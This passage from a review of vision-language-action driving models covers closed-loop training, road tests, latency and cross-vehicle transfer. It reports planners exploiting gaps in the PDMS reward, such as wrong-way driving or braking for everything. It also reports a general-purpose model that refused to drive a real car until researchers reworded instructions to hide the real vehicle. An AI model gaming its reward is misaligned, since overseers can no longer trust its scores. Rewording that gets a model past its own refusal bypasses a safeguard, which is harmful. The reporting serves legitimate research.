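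The team traced the failure to speed. After training on the whole-plan reward, the model made the first part of each plan 0.70 m/s faster than the car's current speed. This hardly affects the score of a single plan. When the researchers made the start of the human's path 1 m/s faster in 300 examples, the score changed by less than 0.001 (on a scale of 0 to 1). But the car carries out only about the first half second of each plan, then plans again from its new, higher speed. If nothing corrects the excess, seven plans in a row add about 5 m/s, or 18 km/h.

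The conflict didn't appear when the team repeated the experiment on NAVSIM scenes, where the whole-plan reward raised the success rate from 88.3% to 89.6%.

The same paper cites a larger photorealistic study, NavSafe-∞ (September 2026), in which Bao, Ruan and colleagues found that open-loop reinforcement fine-tuning can trade safety margin for progress. NavSafe-∞ tests planners in 280 risky situations of 28 kinds, built from real driving logs. According to Gao and colleagues, the best of 20 learned planners handled 62% of the situations, while a rule-based planner handled 81%. The PDMS formula may explain this trade-off, since leading planners can gain points mainly through progress and lose none for driving closer to the car ahead until they fail the time-to-collision check.

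Selecting plans by open-loop quality can have a similar effect without changing the model. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) describes small networks that learn to predict a plan's open-loop quality and help choose between candidates. On NavSafe-∞, these networks raised ReCogDrive's success rate from 29.4% to 31.1%. With Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim, the car made more progress and left the road less often, but collisions increased slightly.

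*DriveZero* (2026) shows that training on recordings can improve closed-loop driving if the model copies something better than the recorded human path. It uses reinforcement learning to train a teacher that receives the true positions of other road users, then trains a camera-based planner to copy the teacher on recorded images. The planner never drove in a simulator during training, yet it had the best HUGSIM score in the paper's comparison of planners not trained on that benchmark. However, Gao and colleagues note that the best published HUGSIM score for such planners is less than half of the maximum.

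### Training on the model's own mistakes

DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations the model itself reaches, addresses covariate shift more directly. Gao and colleagues used it to produce the model that passed the most turns in AlpaSim and Odyssey. They started from the lane-keeping model of openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, which isn't designed for turns at junctions. They kept its image-processing part fixed and trained only 5% of its parameters.

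The original model passed 19% of the turns in AlpaSim. Further training on recordings raised this to 51%, and DAgger in AlpaSim raised it to 76%. The full training also raised the pass rate in the two simulators it didn't use, from 11% to 56% in Odyssey and from 3% to 47% in HUGSIM. Leaving out the examples from situations the model had reached by its own driving lowered the pass rate by 9 points in AlpaSim, 14 in Odyssey and 15 in HUGSIM, so most of the improvement came from the rest of the training.

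Gao and colleagues then pushed the car off its line at a turn and trained the model on the recovery. When they deliberately caused the same kind of deviation in testing, the model recovered in 23 of 27 cases, compared with 14 for a version trained equally long without the new data. Yet it did not pass more turns in normal driving in any of the three simulators, apparently because the artificial errors were not the ones that make the model fail.

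Takeover data comes from a model's real failures. An expert takes control when the model is about to make a mistake, and the recording then contains both the model's bad plan and the expert's correction. Developers can train on the correction directly, or use the two as a preference pair. A common loss for such pairs is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p_w / q_w) − log(p_l / q_l)])

Here p_w and p_l are the model's probabilities for the preferred and the rejected path, q_w and q_l are the same probabilities before this training, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 1, if the preferred path becomes twice as likely and the rejected path half as likely, the loss falls to 0.22.

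TakeVLA learned from expert takeovers. On Bench2Drive, its Driving Score is almost 4 points higher than SimLingo's and its success rate is 6 points higher. These gaps are an upper estimate of what the takeovers contributed, since TakeVLA may differ from SimLingo in other ways. AnchorVLA raised SimLingo's success rate by more than 6 points by changing only the output format.

Lin and colleagues leave the original planner unchanged and train an additional network to correct its plans. They rotate, rescale and slightly disturb the planner's paths, run them in reconstructed nuScenes scenes, and keep the ones with the highest rewards. The correcting network learns from these runs, and another network learns to predict how well each corrected plan will turn out over a longer drive. On 70 HUGSIM scenes similar to the training data, this raised UniAD's score from 19.4 to 66.4 out of 100, VAD's from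 31.9 to 67.0, and that of LTF, a camera-only version of TransFuser, from 46.7 to 60.0. Extra data alone doesn't explain the gains, since other planners trained on the same generated data scored at most 45.1, and the blind AD-MLP scored 6.5.

The clearest comparison of open-loop and closed-loop training for VLA models concerns a single danger, a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, inserted such pedestrians into reconstructed nuScenes scenes and used a rule-based program to supply the correct driving. They trained the models for five rounds in open loop, each time adding more scenes of the kinds in which the models failed most often, and then for two rounds in closed loop. The table gives the results of closed-loop tests in 163 new scenarios.

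| Model | Training | Hits the pedestrian | Passes safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Original | 35.6% | 59.5% |
| AutoVLA | + open-loop training | 74.9% | 22.7% |
| AutoVLA | + closed-loop training | 12.3% | 78.5% |
| ReCogDrive | Original | 43.6% | 15.3% |
| ReCogDrive | + open-loop training | 9.8% | 42.9% |
| ReCogDrive | + closed-loop training | 4.9% | 85.9% |

Open-loop training more than doubled AutoVLA's collisions, even though the share of open-loop test moments at which its plan avoided the pedestrian rose from 26.1% to 57.9%. The same kind of training helped ReCogDrive in both tests. A developer looking only at the open-loop results would have expected both models to drive better.

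### Costs of training in closed loop

A simulator has to produce new camera images for every plan that the model tries. On one GPU, the video-generating network in *Beyond the Benchmark* needed 17 seconds for a four-second drive, so trying eight plans in each of 32 scenes would take 73 minutes. The Toyota team also tried a shortcut that keeps the recorded images and updates only the ego state, so the model receives its own speed and position but the human driver's view of the road. Each drive then takes 0.9 seconds, and all 256 take less than four minutes. With an added reward for starting each plan at a human-like speed, the shortcut succeeded in 95.2% of events, compared with 93.0% for reinforcement learning with generated images, a difference of only two events out of 90. The shortcut works because the car stays close to the recorded path for a few seconds, so it probably wouldn't suit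 long drives.

Using reconstructed scenes also takes a lot of computing power. *AXE* (2026), an entry to NVIDIA's AlpaSim challenge, used 1,761 reconstructed scenes, 48 parallel simulators and eight high-end GPUs to update only about half a million added parameters in a planner with 48 million.

Simulated images also limit what a model can learn. Lin and colleagues throw away runs that stray too far from the recorded path because the images become unreliable there, so training leaves out the largest mistakes, the ones a car most needs to recover from. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey from NVIDIA, names rendering costs and the difference between simulation and reality as the main complications of closed-loop training for end-to-end models.

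Some methods are called "closed-loop" even though they don't use a simulator. *CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for training in which all the feedback comes from recorded scenes and the car never drives. The loop runs between the network that proposes plans and the one that scores them.

### Rewards that a model can exploit

A model trained with a score as its reward tends to exploit whatever the score leaves out. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of plans that differed in whether the car drove in the correct lane or against the traffic. The wrong-way plans covered an average of 8.8 metres in the wrong direction, yet the average difference in PDMS was only 0.00002 on a scale of 0 to 1, because the scoring code they used gave the direction check no weight. When ReCogDrive was trained with PDMS as its reward, its score for driving in the correct direction fell from 98.0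 to 96.7 while its PDMS rose. NoRD's direction score improved under the same reward, so such a decline is not certain.

A reward based only on avoiding collisions encourages a car to brake for everything. To guard against this, Luo and colleagues paired every pedestrian scene with a matching scene without the pedestrian, in which the car should keep going. When they left the matching scenes out of ReCogDrive's training, the share of test moments without a predicted collision rose from 75.1% to 94.4%, but the car's progress in scenes without a pedestrian fell from 66.9% to 22.4%. Before the extra training, LAW, a planner without a language model, never hit a pedestrian in closed loop, but it covered only 4% of the expected distance.

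## Evidence from real vehicles

In a road test, a model drives in the closed loop that simulators try to copy, with real light and weather and other drivers who react to the car. Few road tests of VLA models have been published. Yang and colleagues point out that a test requires a suitable car, safety drivers and permits, which most university groups can't get, and that existing results are hard to compare because the cars, sensors, situations and measures all differ.

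### Tests with a safety driver

The British company Wayve tested an early VLA model, LINGO-2 (2024), on public roads (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, *DrivingBench*, 2026). NVIDIA's researchers later tested Alpamayo-R1 in a car in city traffic, and report that it handled complex situations without human intervention. In their one illustrated example, the car stops at a red light and takes its turn when the light changes.

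*Alpamayo-R1* concludes that the improvements seen in simulation carried over to the road, but it gives no distance, number of drives or weather conditions for the tests. Supporting that conclusion would require driving versions with and without reasoning text on the same roads and comparing them. The tests would also have to cover enough distance, since even 100 km without an intervention would be statistically compatible with a true rate of up to three interventions per 100 km.

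In *EponaX* (2026), the Chinese company Horizon Robotics reports a road test in which its EponaX planner drove about 240 km in Shanghai, three laps on each of four urban routes. The test included night driving, rain and stretches of highway. The safety driver made 3 to 5 safety-related interventions per 100 km, or 7 to 12 in total, which is roughly one per hour at the average speed of 25 km/h. Twelve interventions in 240 km would be consistent with a true rate of about 3 to 9 per 100 km, so another planner would need a very different result to be clearly better or worse.

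EponaX differs from a typical camera-only VLA model. Horizon calls it a world-action model because it learns to predict how the scene will look up to 20 seconds ahead, although the car uses only the part that plans the path. Its core is a 2-billion-parameter language model that processes images from six cameras but outputs no text. It also receives much more route information than the three-way command in WOD-E2E provides, including recommended lanes and speed limits.

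On NAVSIM, EponaX reached a PDMS of 92.5, about two points below the human drivers. On the road, a safety driver had to step in every 20 to 33 km, which one couldn't have predicted from that small gap. The two results are only loosely comparable, because an intervention isn't a crash and NAVSIM tests four-second plans, while the road version plans six seconds ahead.

Intervention rates are also an imperfect measure. A safety driver takes over before anyone knows whether the car would have crashed, and a nervous driver takes over more often than a relaxed one. A developer can lower its rate by choosing easy routes. Other software, such as automatic emergency braking, can correct a planner's mistake without the driver intervening. Two companies' rates are therefore comparable only if they used similar routes, takeover rules and backup systems.

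Yang and colleagues list three more planners with real-vehicle tests: HDP, DriveAnchor and RAD-2. They class HDP and DriveAnchor as trajectory-generating planners rather than VLA models, so these tests add little evidence about VLA models.

### How far the car travels between plans

A car keeps moving while its computer plans, and at 50 km/h it covers 13.9 metres every second. With the fast 2024 version of EMMA, which produced three plans per second, the car would travel 4.6 metres between plans. At ten plans per second, it would travel 1.4 metres.

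The car can take up to twice the interval between plans to react. If a pedestrian steps out just after the cameras have recorded their images, the plan being computed doesn't account for the pedestrian, and the car can react only when the one after it is ready. At 50 km/h, the car may have travelled 9.3 metres by then with three plans per second, or 2.8 metres with ten. Hard braking at 8 m/s² takes another 12 metres. On a quiet road the delay matters much less, because each plan covers several seconds and the controller keeps following the latest one.

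NVIDIA's researchers measured where the time goes in Alpamayo-R1:

| Step | Path only | Reasoning, then path | Reasoning, then path as tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding the images | 3 ms | 3 ms | 3 ms |
| Processing all inputs | 17 ms | 17 ms | 17 ms |
| Writing the reasoning (40 tokens) | – | 70 ms | 70 ms |
| Producing the path | 9 ms | 9 ms | 222 ms |
| Total | 29 ms | 99 ms | 312 ms |
| Distance travelled at 50 km/h | 0.4 m | 1.4 m | 4.3 m |

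Each token takes about 1.75 milliseconds to generate, so the length of the output determines most of the delay. A 100-token reasoning text would take about 175 milliseconds, more than the 100 milliseconds that the researchers treat as the usual real-time limit. Flow matching saves time because it produces the whole path in five short steps instead of 127 tokens.

The 99-millisecond figure comes from a benchmark on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a powerful workstation graphics card. Yang and colleagues cite it as an example of measurement on automotive-grade hardware, but a chip built into an ordinary car would probably be slower. They also observe that many papers on driving models report no computing time, although measuring it doesn't require a car.

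EponaX plans ten times per second on the car itself. To reach this speed, it compresses the images from the five surrounding cameras to a sixteenth of their original number of tokens and keeps more detail for the front camera. The large network runs only once per plan, while the smaller path generator runs five times.

### What breaks on a different car

A model may also have to drive a car other than the one that recorded its training data. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (November 2026), the Toyota team tested released models on recordings from its own vehicles. The planning test used a single 51-minute drive through a city centre and scored 13 openly available planners with an extended PDMS that also covers stop signs, crosswalks and people directing traffic.

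All 13 planners scored below the human driver (0.913) and PDM-Closed (0.880), which again received true positions. DrivoR did best, with 0.782. That is 13 points out of 100 behind the human driver, while on NAVSIM the gap is only about one point. AutoVLA, a VLA model, scored 0.680. The most frequent failure was driving into the stopped car ahead when a queue began to move. Nine of the planners chose to do this in at least half of the frames in which the car was waiting in a queue.

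The order of the planners changed as well. For the seven that have a PDMS in the NAVSIM comparisons above, the rank correlation between PDMS and the scores from the Toyota drive is only 0.29. Hydra-MDP, which has one of the lowest PDMS of the seven, came second on the Toyota drive. One drive and seven planners are too few to establish a pattern, but these results give little reason to choose a planner for a new car by its NAVSIM rank.

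Part of the problem was the camera. A fixed program can redraw the new car's images as the original camera would have taken them. This alone raised the score of SimWAM, the planner the team later trained further, from 0.623 to 0.691.

Further training on the new car's recordings then introduced a shortcut. The planner learned to slow down when its acceleration input showed that the human driver had already started braking. The team found this by changing only that input. To prevent it, they calculated the ego state from past positions alone, set the acceleration to zero in half of the training examples and added random noise to it in the rest.

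Object detection failed more completely. On a new car with five cameras, a detector trained on nuScenes had a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.041, even though it received the correct camera positions and angles. mAP runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a detector finds most vehicles in the right places with few false alarms. Redrawing the images raised the score to 0.200. Correcting for camera height had little effect on this car (0.207).

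The largest gain came from correcting the time between memory updates. The detector had learned to update its memory every half second, but the new cameras delivered ten frames per second. Such a mismatch can make parked cars seem to move. If a detector's estimate of a parked car's position shifts by 4 centimetres between updates, the car's apparent speed is 0.08 m/s when updates are half a second apart and 0.4 m/s when they are a tenth of a second apart. Restoring the half-second updates raised the mAP to 0.420. None of these corrections changed the network's weights.

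To test how much detection affects driving, the team ran PDM-Closed in 16-second simulations. It succeeded in 89.7% of events with true positions, 71.4% with the detector's uncorrected output and 79.9% with the corrected output. The team showed what goes wrong when a model moves to a different car, but they tested the planners only on recordings and in simulation, so how well the repaired planner drives on a road remains unknown. The corrected detector memory runs in the driving software on one of the team's cars.

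### General-purpose models driving a Corolla

Ramabadran and colleagues tested whether general-purpose models could drive a real car without special training. They connected four models to a 2022 Toyota Corolla in a parking lot, on a 127-metre lane marked with cones. A model could request camera images, set the steering, speed and duration of a movement, or stop the car. Each model had up to three attempts in one conversation and reviewed its mistakes after each failure.

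The car kept executing the last command while the model computed the next one, and braked when the old one expired. The table shows how far along the course each attempt got and the median time a model took to send a movement command after its previous action.

| Model | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Time before a command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | – | 4.9 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% | 22.2 s |
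| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% | 12.5 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% | 5.4 s |

GPT-6 Astra reached the finish 4 minutes and 44 seconds after its first command, at an average of about 1.6 km/h. Ramabadran and colleagues estimate that a person would need well under a minute. The car typically moved about 4 metres between the last image Astra received and its next command. At 50 km/h, a car would travel 68 metres during a 4.9-second delay.

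Eight of the eleven attempts ended at the first corner, where the models misjudged which side of a line of cones the lane was on. The models usually identified the mistake correctly when they reviewed their attempts, but only Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 then drove much better. After its first failure, Astra proposed driving more slowly near bends. On its second attempt, it kept to 0.8 m/s or less and requested images 33 times, up from 13.

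The wording of the task affected whether Astra would drive. During development, it often refused to control a physical car, and it refused even earlier when assured that a licensed driver had a foot over the brake. It drove on every attempt once the researchers removed most references to a real vehicle from the instructions and from the car software's messages.

The test had no traffic and a speed limit of 12.6 km/h, and a human ended all ten failed attempts by braking. Each model had only one conversation, and the scores depend partly on how far from the centre of the lane a car can be and still count as making progress. With a limit of 3 metres instead of 4, Astra's first attempt would have scored 17%. Still, one model completed a simple course using only knowledge from general training, which is the kind of transfer that developers of driving VLA models hope for. A dedicated VLA model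 has to do the same at least ten times faster and among other road users.

### Production cars and the argument over VLA

Some carmakers already describe their systems as VLA models. Sia (2026), in *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips*, reports that the Chinese carmaker XPeng has adapted its second-generation VLA model to run in real time on NVIDIA's Orin-X, a chip for cars. This lets XPeng offer the model in cars with two of these chips. The company trained a small image encoder to imitate a larger one. The small encoder condenses the images from seven cameras before the language model processes them. XPeng also adapted its own software to the chip.

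XPeng states that these changes made the model up to 40 times faster. According to the article, a conventional vision-language model can take several seconds per run on an Orin-X. A 40-fold gain would cut a run of 4 seconds to 100 milliseconds, but the article gives neither XPeng's starting time nor its final time. All of the article's figures come from XPeng's own WeChat post, and it includes no independent measurements or on-road results.

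Outside scrutiny of production systems usually comes from regulators, but NHTSA's Tesla investigation isn't known to involve a VLA model. So production cars, which drive the most miles, provide little public evidence about how well VLA models drive.

Chinese companies disagree about whether a driving model needs language. The trade newspaper 中国汽车报 describes the dispute as VLA against "end-to-end" (*VLA与端到端博弈再起，自动驾驶又行至十字路口？*, 2026). Here, "end-to-end" means a network that turns sensor input into driving commands without a language component, although VLA models are also end-to-end in the broader sense.

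Supporters of the simpler design argue that it reacts faster, has fewer parts that can fail and drives more like a person. Critics reply that its decisions are hard to explain, it reasons poorly about unusual scenes and it needs a lot of labelled data. Supporters of VLA models claim that they understand complex scenes better, give explanations in words and respond to spoken requests, such as finding a petrol station. Sceptics reply that adding a language module doesn't produce a system designed for driving, and may not make the system safe or reliable enough.

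The newspaper names no experts and gives no measurements, but some of these claims can be checked against published tests. The speed argument has support, since writing the reasoning takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds in Alpamayo-R1. The complaint about labelled data is weaker, because imitation learning needs no manual labels. The value of written explanations is uncertain, because results are mixed on whether Alpamayo's text influences its path. The most important question for safety is whether language helps in unusual scenes. To answer it on the road, a company would have to drive both designs on the same routes, with the same cameras and the same rules for taking over, and publish every intervention.
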